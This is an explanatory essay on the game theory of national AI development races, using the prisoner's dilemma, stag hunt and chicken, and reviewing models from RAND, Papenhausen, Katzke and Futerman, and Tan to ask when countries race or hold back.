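# Speed or Safety, Sprinting Alone or Keeping Pace: The Strategic Choice in National AI Development

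## The two choices, and the game theory needed to follow them

An AI race is a competition among countries or companies to be first to build a more capable AI system. Governments are most concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at such work. A government in an AI race has two choices to make: how much safety to give up for speed, and whether to try for a long lead or stay level with its rivals.

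The first decision, between speed and safety, arises because money, engineers and compute (the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models) are scarce. If a team spends a month testing a system for dangerous behaviour, it loses a month of work on the next system. Racing means developing as fast as possible and accepting less safety work than one would choose without a rival. Pacing means holding development to a chosen speed, usually expecting rivals to do the same.

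The second decision is whether to sprint alone, which means trying to get well ahead of every rival, or to keep pace, which means matching their speed. A country can try to get ahead without cutting corners on safety, so this decision is separate from the first, although people often confuse the two. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, mentions three ways to get ahead. A country can shift resources from risk mitigation to development, promote innovation at home, which mostly means spending more, or slow its rival, for example with export controls, which restrict the sale of a technology abroad.

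Only the first of these gives up safety directly. Spending more costs money, and slowing the rival invites retaliation. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. In the model, economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but in a single round both end up choosing sabotage.

A country can also use its lead to make development safer. A frontrunner twelve months ahead of its rival can spend ten of those months on testing and still arrive first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes this in an early formal model, in which teams get ahead by skimping on precautions, but a team with a big enough lead can take them and still win. But if a country gains six months by skipping six months of tests, running the tests afterwards uses up the whole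 lead. A government that wants the lead for other reasons, such as military ones, will also be reluctant to give it up for testing. Keeping pace doesn't guarantee caution either, since two countries can be level while both race as fast as they can.

### Who the players are

Abraham and colleagues describe several overlapping races, among states, firms and researchers, with different incentives in each. For a state, what counts is often its strength relative to a rival. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expresses this as a formula for national security:

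*U* = *m*(own) − *ψ* · *m*(rival)

Here *m* is AI capability and *ψ* is a rivalry coefficient. If *ψ* is 1.5, a ten-point gain by the rival reduces a country's security as much as a fifteen-point loss in its own capability. By this measure, a country that pauses development to do safety work while its rival continues loses security, even if its own systems are as good as before.

An AI developer competes for customers, investors and staff, and its closest rival may be in the same city. It can also go out of business, whereas large states rarely collapse. Abraham and colleagues give the example of Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who pushed the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Developers and governments both face the risk of a shared catastrophe, a disaster that harms every competitor no matter who caused it, such as losing control of an AI system. A developer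 that causes one bears only a small part of the damage.

Companies that only use AI have less at stake. An insurer deciding when to let AI handle claims is buying someone else's product. If it adopts the system too early and the system fails, the insurer and its customers bear most of the losses. Waiting too long leaves it with higher costs than its competitors, but it can usually copy what worked for them. Its first-mover advantage, meaning how much better it is to reach a capability first than second, may be small or negative. A government that expects AGI to decide the military balance will consider its own first-mover advantage very large.

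### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

Game theorists reduce a situation like this to the players, the options open to each, and a payoff for every combination of options. A payoff is a number for how good the outcome is for that player, with everything the player cares about already in it. The numbers in the two tables below come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), its background paper for that year's economics prize; "paces" and "races" replace the original labels. Country A's payoff comes first in each cell. This is the prisoner's dilemma:

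| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A expects B to pace, racing gives A 3 and pacing gives it 2, so A races. If A expects B to race, racing gives A 1 and pacing gives it 0, so A races again. An option that is best whatever the other side does is called a dominant strategy. B has the same payoffs, so racing is its dominant strategy too. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had paced. This result is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. If A alone switched to pacing, it would drop from 1 to 0. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at RAND in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker named it the prisoner's dilemma, after two suspects under separate interrogation who each do better by betraying the other.

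Raise the payoffs for both pacing and both racing, and the problem changes. The second table is a coordination game of the kind known as a stag hunt:

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Pacing is now the best reply to pacing (4 against 3), and racing is still the best reply to racing (2 against 0), so neither country has a dominant strategy. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both countries pace and one where both race, and both countries prefer the first. The stag hunt gets its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if every one of them stays at his post, while any of them can leave to chase a rabbit.

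Doubt about the other side stands in the way. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will pace. Pacing then gives A 4*q* on average, racing gives 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), and pacing is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. A government that is 60% sure of its rival's restraint will race, although both countries want the same outcome. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that rational players who did not doubt each other would settle on the peaceful equilibrium, a view that some game theorists reject. He also saw that a little doubt could upset it. His example was a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to.

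The two games need different remedies. In the coordination game, good evidence that its rival is pacing is enough to make a country pace too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even perfect evidence changes nothing, because a country does best by racing while its rival paces. Something has to change the payoffs, and repeated play might do so. Suppose the countries play the game in the first table repeatedly, and each threatens to race forever once the other has raced. A country that breaks the truce gets 3 once and 1 in every later round, while keeping the truce gives it 2 every round. Keeping the truce is at least as good as breaking it if the chance of another round is at least one half. Abraham and colleagues point out that this is difficult to apply to AGI, because the game ends when somebody builds it, leaving no later round in which to punish them.

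Sources disagree about which table fits AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, while *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a high enough risk of catastrophe makes it a stag hunt. The post also uses nuclear weapons to show that the same two rivals can be in both games at once. Suppose building the weapons costs 1, and a country that alone has them can take 2 from the other. Building is then the dominant choice, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. But if the victim of an attack can strike back, the decision to use the weapons is a stag hunt. An attacker ends up at −2 instead of the 0 it would have had by refraining, so each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it.

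### Chicken and deadlock

In chicken, the worst outcome for both sides is that neither gives way. The Academy's example is a territorial dispute in which each country can mobilise its army or refrain. If only one mobilises, it takes the territory; if both do, there is probably a war, which is worse for each than losing the territory. If neither country leaves its choice to chance, the outcome is stable only when exactly one mobilises. Each therefore has a reason to be the first to commit to mobilising, visibly and irreversibly, and the danger is that both commit.

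In an illustrative example, taking the territory is worth 3, a peaceful division 2, giving way 1 and war 0. If the countries have no way to tell which of them should yield, the remaining equilibrium is for each to mobilise with a probability of 50%, so both mobilise 25% of the time. Raising the payoff for giving way from 1 to 1.5 lowers the chance that each country mobilises to 40%, and the chance that both do to 16%. The Academy concludes that improving the loser's payoff matters as much as limiting the winner's gain. In an AI race, the loser's payoff is what a country can expect if its rival reaches AGI first.

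In Deadlock, as in a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the dominant choice, but the players also prefer joint racing to joint restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate about. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which each round has this structure. Two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round, and two safe ones earn 1 each. Over the whole race, however, unsafe development builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, and two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13%, both would be better off safe, and the race as a whole is a social dilemma even though no single round is.

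The security formula from *Some Simple Economics of AGI* has a similar gap. If both countries add one unit of capability, each one's security changes by 1 − *ψ*. This is a gain when *ψ* is below 1, so the formula alone describes a deadlock. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if *ψ* is above 1 or if one adds the danger of catastrophe, which the formula omits. Much of the argument over AI races depends on how large that danger is.

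*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, applies these games to AI policy, treating capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

### From arms races and patent races to AI

Schelling developed his ideas during the first nuclear arms race. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether two rational players who fully understand their predicament can still end up attacking because each one's fear of what the other fears multiplies a small initial risk. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that almost all real conflicts involve some common interests, unlike games such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

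*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to relations between states. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid a foreign coast or cut off a rival's colonies. Other countries therefore had reason to arm, whatever Britain intended. Large AI data centres pose the same problem, since an outsider cannot easily tell whether the compute inside serves hospitals or military planners.

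Jervis thought the fear of being exploited did the most to drive the dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, for example, argued that the American margin of safety was large enough that a Russian lead would not endanger the country. The programme's advocates replied that catastrophe was nearly certain if the Russians built the bomb first. Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and favoured a British railway. It did not consider the case in which neither country builds. Leaving the corresponding cell out of the tables above makes it hard to argue against racing.

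Economists began studying races with patents, where the first inventor takes most of the reward. In several early models, including Loury's (1979), a firm's past research had no effect on its current chance of discovery, so no firm could be ahead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) let accumulated experience affect that chance, and found that even a tiny head start could make the other firm give up at once, unless it could leapfrog the leader. Where leapfrogging was possible, firms competed hard while they were nearly even, and the follower dropped out once the gap grew too wide.

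Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found that the leader puts in more effort than the follower, that both speed up if the follower draws level, and that rivalry pushes spending above the level that would maximise their joint profits. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, also found that leaders try harder and that effort rises as the gap closes. But in a later laboratory test of their model, *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, leaders invested no more than followers who were reasonably close behind.

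The loser of a patent race loses only what it spent on research. Writers on AI added a disaster that harms winner and loser alike. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote an essay on arms races towards AI capable of speeding up AI research, and their formal model with Bostrom followed two years later. Recent work combines the two traditions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the patent-race models and splits the incentive to race into impatience, the harm a developer does to others, and the contest for the prize. Fudenberg has returned to the subject with Koh in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which studies two firms that choose how fast to advance while a common disaster threatens both.

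Governments and companies now face this choice in practice. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on pacing development. In September, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and the Washington think tank Brookings released the podcast *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*

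## When the race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is a coordination game

The payoffs in the last section's two tables were assumed. To tell which table fits AI, one has to derive the payoffs from quantities a government could at least try to estimate, such as the value of being first and the damage that haste might do. Abraham and colleagues do this with four numbers.

### The RAND model

Two identical countries each choose, once and at the same time, between baseline development (pacing) and accelerated development (racing), which takes resources away from risk mitigation. Exactly one of them will develop AGI whatever they choose, so a country that paces develops more carefully but can't stop AGI from arriving.

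The country that gets there first receives *A*. The other receives *B*, which is what it gains from adopting a system that its rival built. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If one races and the other paces, the slower country still wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. If either country races, both pay a cost *c*, which covers the danger of losing control of the system, of misuse for weapons, and of war between the powers. The expected payoffs, with Country 1's first in each cell, are:

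| | Country 2 paces | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 paces | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*, 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*, (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| Country 1 races | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*, *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c*, 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

Suppose Country 2 paces. If Country 1 switches from pacing to racing, its chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and being first is worth *A* − *B* more than being second. The switch therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to its expected payoff and subtracts *c*. If the amount added is larger than *c*, racing is the better reply to pacing.

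Now suppose Country 2 races. Country 1 pays *c* whatever it does, so *c* drops out of the comparison, and racing again gains it (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). This is always positive as long as being first is better than being second. So racing is always the best reply to racing, and the type of game depends on a single comparison:

- If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma.
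- If it is less than *c*, they are in a coordination game.

As an illustration, let *A* be 10, *B* 2 and *x* 0.3. Racing against a pacing rival raises a country's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the dividing line is at 1.6. Country 1's payoffs on either side of the line are:

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 6 | 6 |
| Country 1 races alone | 6.6 | 4.6 |
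| Country 1 paces alone | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |

When *c* is 1, Country 1 does better by racing whether its rival paces (6.6 versus 6) or races (5 versus 3.4). Both countries end up with 5, although they could each have had 6 by pacing. When *c* is 3, racing against a pacing rival yields only 4.6, so joint restraint is stable. Joint racing is also stable, because a country whose rival races gets 3 by racing and only 1.4 by pacing.

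Even for a country on the right side of the line, pacing is better only if the country thinks the probability that its rival will show restraint is above 1.6/*c*. That threshold is 53% at *c* = 3 and 10% at *c* = 16. A country that thinks racing is only slightly too dangerous needs to be almost certain that its rival will show restraint.

Governments can move the line. A credible promise by the winner to share enough of the benefits to raise *B* from 2 to 6 would lower the line to 0.8, and a *c* of 1 would then be enough to make restraint stable. If arriving second were better than arriving first, pacing would be the best choice whatever the rival did. Abraham and colleagues consider a second-mover advantage plausible but leave it out of the model. They also leave out unequal competitors, who may each face a different game.

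The model's least secure assumption is that one racing country creates the whole danger, *c*, and a second adds nothing, so a country never gains by holding back against a racing rival. Suppose instead that one racer lowers every country's payoff by 1 and two together lower it by 3. In the example, a country facing a racer would then get 3.4 by pacing and 3 by racing, so it would hold back, and the game would be chicken.

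*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on whether speed adds danger. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest risk comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI, in which states misjudge each other's capabilities, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as the systems improve. If Kreps is right, *c* is small or even negative, and the argument for pacing becomes much weaker. But her argument depends on transparency as well as speed, and a race gives each side reasons for secrecy.

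### Repeating the game until AGI arrives

Countries can revise their choices as the technology develops, so Abraham and colleagues also let them play in rounds. In each round, nobody reaches AGI with probability *p*, in which case the countries collect an interim return from their progress and play again. This return is *r* for each country if both pace, *u* for each if both race, and *t* for a country that races alone.

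If each country has to stick to one course until AGI arrives, pacing is the best reply to pacing when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c* < [*p* / (1 − *p*)] · (*r* − *t*)

The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the average number of rounds before AGI, which is 9 if *p* is 0.9. In the example with *c* = 3, the left side is −1.4, so restraint fails once racing alone earns about 0.16 more per round than joint pacing. That is small next to a prize of 10, so ordinary commercial profits can undo restraint even when both countries consider the race for AGI itself too dangerous.

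Retaliation can help. If each country again threatens to race forever once the other has raced (a grim trigger), keeping an agreement to pace is better than breaking it when

*c* + [*p* / (1 − *p*)] · (*r* − *u*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*t* − *u*)

If the interim returns are zero, the left side is just *c*, and the right side is the old dividing line multiplied by 1 − *p*, the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. The threat works because a country that breaks the agreement gets a head start for only one round, which is useful only if AGI arrives in that round. After that, its rival races too, and both face the full cost *c*. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, the line falls from 1.6 to 0.16, so countries with *c* = 1, which were bound to race in the one-shot game, can now hold back.

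But the threat of retaliation weakens as AGI gets closer. With *c* = 1, it stops working once the chance of AGI in the current round exceeds 62.5%, because the head start will probably decide the race before retaliation matters. At 100%, the countries face the one-shot game again.

The model keeps this chance fixed. If it rises, and both countries can foresee the round in which it will pass 62.5%, the agreement may never start. Both expect it to collapse in that round, so neither has anything to lose by breaking it one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive therefore helps sustain an agreement.

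Interim returns matter most when AGI is far away. Abraham and colleagues show that when *p* is close to 1, restraint can last if joint pacing earns more per round than joint racing (*r* > *u*). This isn't obviously true of AI, since better products earn more money. If *u* is greater, the race meant to punish a country for breaking the agreement earns it more per round than pacing would, and a longer wait weakens the agreement. The threat of punishment also depends on each country being able to see what the other is doing.

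In Root's model, by contrast, repeated play makes the competition worse, as do the prospect of powerful new weapons and the option of striking first. However, a risk of catastrophe that accumulates over time can create the conditions for cooperation.

### How likely a catastrophe has to be

Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, built a simpler model for the August 2026 LessWrong post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. In this model, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, whereas in the RAND model somebody always builds AGI.

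The post answers Hunter Ash's argument that nuclear deterrence works because a country can own the weapons without firing them. Building AGI and using it are the same act, Ash argued, so a country whose rival builds it secretly cannot strike back. He concluded that restraint makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is "well north of 50%".

In Papenhausen's model, everybody gets 0 if nobody builds. A country that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it gets *W*, and the loser gets −*W*. If the winner loses control, both get *D*, a large negative number. Let *k* be the chance of that happening. A country that builds alone can expect (1 − *k*)*W* − *k*|*D*|, where |*D*| is the size of the loss. This is less than 0, the payoff for joint restraint, when

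*k* > *W* / (*W* + |*D*|)

Above this threshold, the game is a stag hunt and restraint is stable. Ash's 50% is the threshold only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Papenhausen considers a ratio of nine conservative.

Passing the threshold doesn't mean that restraint is likely, though. The last column of this table, which uses *W* = 1 and |*D*| = 9, gives the probability of the rival's restraint that a country needs before it will hold back itself:

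| Chance of catastrophe | Build alone | Both build | Hold back alone | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | no amount is enough |
| 11% | −0.10 | −0.99 | −1.88 | 90% |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | 44% |
| 50% | −4.00 | −4.50 | −5.00 | 11% |

At an 11% risk, mutual restraint is stable in theory, but a government that is 85% sure its rival will hold back will still build. At a 50% risk, slight trust in its rival is enough for a government to hold back.

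Ash's worry about losing is partly right. Papenhausen points out that the loser's payoff does not appear in the threshold, so making defeat worse can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise the amount of trust a country needs. By the same calculation, if losing is five times as bad as winning is good, the trust required in the third row rises from 44% to 71%.

The ratio of |*D*| to *W* is also open to dispute. A commenter on the post suggested that winning might be as good as catastrophe is bad, or better. For an individual leader, superintelligence could mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. If catastrophe is only half as bad as winning is good, the threshold rises to 67%. Papenhausen answered that most government leaders don't think about life extension in this context, although the heads of AI companies might. The post notes that two of those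 heads, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. If they also think catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, an estimate of exactly 10% puts them at the threshold, where a country would have to be certain that its rival would cooperate before cooperating itself.

Papenhausen assumes that only the winner's system matters. If a loser's uncontrolled system could also cause a catastrophe, and the risk were high enough, a country would do better to hold back even while its rival built. Joint restraint would then be the only equilibrium. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that the situation is clearly an arms race, since going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

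### Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma

People who want the United States to race assume that the first country to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the country that is ahead.

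A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the system is built, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The rival would refrain if it didn't understand what was happening, but then it wouldn't be racing either. It would also refrain if the leader could hide the project, which is unlikely at the necessary scale, or if the rival expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying adds to the leader's problem, because a rival that can steal the work will erase the lead, while one that can't has more reason to attack.

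Even if the leader avoids a war, it still has to control what it builds, because a system that can defeat every army in the world also threatens its owner. Katzke and Futerman add that only a very sudden jump in capability would give one country such an advantage, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even a fully controlled system would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

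They conclude that each country prefers joint restraint to racing alone, and call this a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each for joint restraint and 1 each for a joint race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The published table reverses these last two payoffs, which doesn't match the game defined in the text.) With these numbers, a country will hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will.

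From this they argue that compliance checks can be far from perfect, because a country needs less trust as the gap between joint restraint and joint racing widens. But this leaves out how bad it is to hold back alone. If superintelligence really is militarily decisive, which is the premise that makes racing so dangerous, a country that misplaces its trust and holds back alone is at its rival's mercy. Changing the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to −20 raises the required trust from 11% to 72%.

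One of their own examples has the same implication. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead. It considers that as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build superintelligence.

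### How large is the first-mover advantage?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness* (2024), that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive economic and military advantage. He thinks the survival of the free world depends on who that is. He wants the United States and its allies to win partly for safety, because a healthy lead would give them a margin for error in a volatile period. He also thinks that only American leadership could bring about a system to stop superintelligence from spreading. Lawfare noted that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his thesis.

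He has little faith in treaties. In a passage that *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, he argues that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to worry about its safety will also see that a few months' delay could leave them permanently behind. In a tight race, "breakout" would be too easy. A country could abandon the agreement, use AI to speed up its own AI research, and gain a decisive advantage before the others responded.

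These beliefs matter a great deal in the RAND model. In the example with *c* = 3, joint restraint was stable because *c* was above the line at 1.6. Raising *A* from 10 to 100 moves the line to 19.6. Even if *A* stays at 10, a breakout that always succeeds brings *x* down to 0 and moves the line to 4. Either change turns the coordination game back into a prisoner's dilemma. His argument about the margin for error also casts doubt on *c* itself, because it implies that speed now can make more safety possible later, if the leader is willing to use its lead that way.

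Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that supporters of racing overrate the prize and underrate the risks. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma and change one payoff at a time. Only the order of the numbers matters:

| | Race alone | Both pace | Both race | Pace alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the risks of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
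| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Adding the risks makes a joint race worse but leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma goes away only once racing alone is no better than joint restraint, so whether it persists depends largely on the disputed size of the prize. The table arguably understates their case because they apply the risks only to a joint race, although a country racing alone could also lose control of its system or provoke an attack.

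They have several reasons to doubt that a lead would be decisive. AI may improve gradually, so a country might have to be perhaps fifteen steps ahead of its rival to dominate it, rather than one. Military strength also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to build them quickly. A follower can catch up more cheaply than the leader can advance, partly by training its own models on the leader's outputs. It can also steal the leader's models. They place AI companies generally at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can stop the best-resourced state attackers. If theft fails, the follower can still resort to sabotage or a missile strike on a data centre.

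Aschenbrenner's best reply is that in an intelligence explosion, AI systems would improve AI research so fast that a small lead would quickly become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such speed would also make it more likely that no human government stays in control, in which case nobody has the advantage. They admit that none of these points is conclusive, and AI itself could help companies secure their models. They also decline to say whether a country should race if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They argue instead that no such certainty exists, and that a country's racing makes its rival more likely to race.

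If they are right about the prize, restraint requires less trust, because a country that wrongly trusts its rival can recover when leads are short and easy to close. Their table doesn't include this effect. The threat of sabotage makes the prize smaller, but it is less reassuring because a missile strike on a data centre could start the war that both sides want to avoid.

The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, gives a further reason to doubt the decisive advantage. He argues that AGI won't let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such an operation in realistic conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. Even a country with a huge economic and conventional military lead could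 not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. On this view, the first country to build AGI could still gain a large economic advantage, but its military advantage, which matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument, would be limited.

Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, warns that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. In the RAND model both countries share the same estimates. Suppose instead that one government follows Fearon and puts *A* at 10, the other follows Aschenbrenner and puts it at 100, and both put *c* at 3. The government that expects a decisive prize will race whatever its rival does. If the other government knows this, it will race too, even though it would have preferred restraint, which was stable under its own estimates.

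## Why rivals may race even when they expect to lose by it

In most of the models in the last section, a large enough risk of catastrophe makes restraint stable. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) argues that the size of a shared catastrophe doesn't affect when countries deploy AGI, so they may deploy it even when they expect to lose by doing so.

Tan, a finance scholar, asks why the United States and China are speeding up AGI development even though the technology is extremely uncertain. In real options theory, uncertainty makes the right to invest later more valuable, because a firm that waits can learn more before it spends money it can't get back. In a patent race, enough uncertainty can lead every firm to hold off.

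### The loss that cancels

In Tan's model, two countries each decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. A safe system is worth *V*, which moves up and down at random over time, and deploying it costs *I*. The leader keeps most of the value and the follower gets a share *S*. The chance that the system is safe, *π*, rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If the system is unsafe, each country loses *D*. The expected payoffs are:

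Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is in both payoffs, because holding back doesn't protect a country from its rival's system. When a country compares leading with following, the loss cancels. Leading becomes the better choice once *V* reaches

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

This trigger does not contain *D*. But deployment is worth its risk only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires *V* to be above

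(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

Tan calls the range between the two values the suicide region. Suppose *I* is 1, the winner takes everything (*S* = 0) and the chance of safe deployment is 0.8:

| | *D* = 20 | *D* = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Value at which a country deploys | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Value at which deployment is worth its risk to the leader | 6.25 | 51.25 |
| Value at which it is worth its risk to both countries together | 11.25 | 101.25 |

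The last row is higher because both countries suffer the catastrophe. If *D* is 20 and AGI is worth 3, the leader's expected payoff is −2.6 and the follower's is −4. A country deploys because it expects to lose 1.4 less than if its rival went first. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms race despite a negative expected value once the market is large enough.

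### When each side thinks it is the safer developer

A country may believe that its own system would be safer than its rival's. The expected losses then no longer cancel, and the difference between them is a further reason to go first. In a winner-takes-all race, the trigger becomes

(*I* − *D*(*π*<sub>own</sub> − *π*<sub>rival</sub>)) / *π*<sub>own</sub>

If a country puts its own chance of safe deployment at 80% and its rival's at 78%, its trigger falls from 1.25 to 0.75. In this case, greater fear of catastrophe makes the country deploy sooner. If *D* is 50 instead of 20, the trigger falls to zero, and the country would deploy a system with no economic value just to keep its rival from deploying first.

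Both countries can hold this belief, although at most one can be right. Tan finds the same reasoning among heads of AI companies, such as Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a corrective to less trustworthy competitors. A country that shared its safety methods would have less reason to race, because it would have less to fear from its rival's system.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear stand-off. A country that strikes first has probability *π* of destroying the enemy's arsenal and gaining *V*. Otherwise it suffers retaliation and loses *D*. A country that holds back survives, and Tan sets its payoff at 0. A first strike is then worthwhile only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. This threshold rises with *D*, so more destructive weapons make both sides more cautious. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan concludes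 that mutually assured destruction cannot deter countries from racing to AGI, because they face the danger whether they deploy or wait.

But with *S* at 0, the formula for a first strike is the same as the one for when AGI is worth its risk, and the same numbers give 6.25. The whole contrast comes from the payoff for waiting, because the rival in Tan's nuclear case also waits, while the rival in the AGI case deploys at once. A nuclear power that expected an attack within the hour would not value waiting at 0 either.

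Tan has a reason for treating the two cases differently. Like Hunter Ash, Tan thinks that a country that has lost the race to AGI could not strike back. It could, however, threaten to act before the race is lost. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal called mutually assured AI malfunction, in which countries deter each other from seeking a decisive lead by threatening to sabotage projects that pursue one. Only the country that pushes ahead would bear the loss from sabotage, so that loss would not cancel out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect such threats to slow AI development but not to stop it permanently, and they warn that a country might attack a data centre because it misjudged what was happening inside.

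*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions a nuclear case that is closer to Tan's model. During the development of the atomic bomb, there was a serious fear that setting it off would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Calculations before the test showed that the probability was small, but if it had been large enough, every country would have preferred that nobody build the bomb, even though they would all have shared the loss.

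### If neither country deploys

Tan's comparison leaves out this possibility. Either a country deploys, or its rival deploys at the same moment and at the same risk. Suppose instead that both can wait, that this is worth 0 to each, and that if both try to deploy, each has a 50% chance of being first. If AGI is worth 3 and *D* is 20, the payoffs, with Country A's first, are:

| | B waits | B deploys |
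|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −4, −2.6 |
| A deploys | −2.6, −4 | −3.3, −3.3 |

This is a coordination game. A country does best to wait if it thinks its rival is more than 21% likely to wait. This threshold depends on the size of the catastrophe, *D*, and falls to 2% if *D* is 200.

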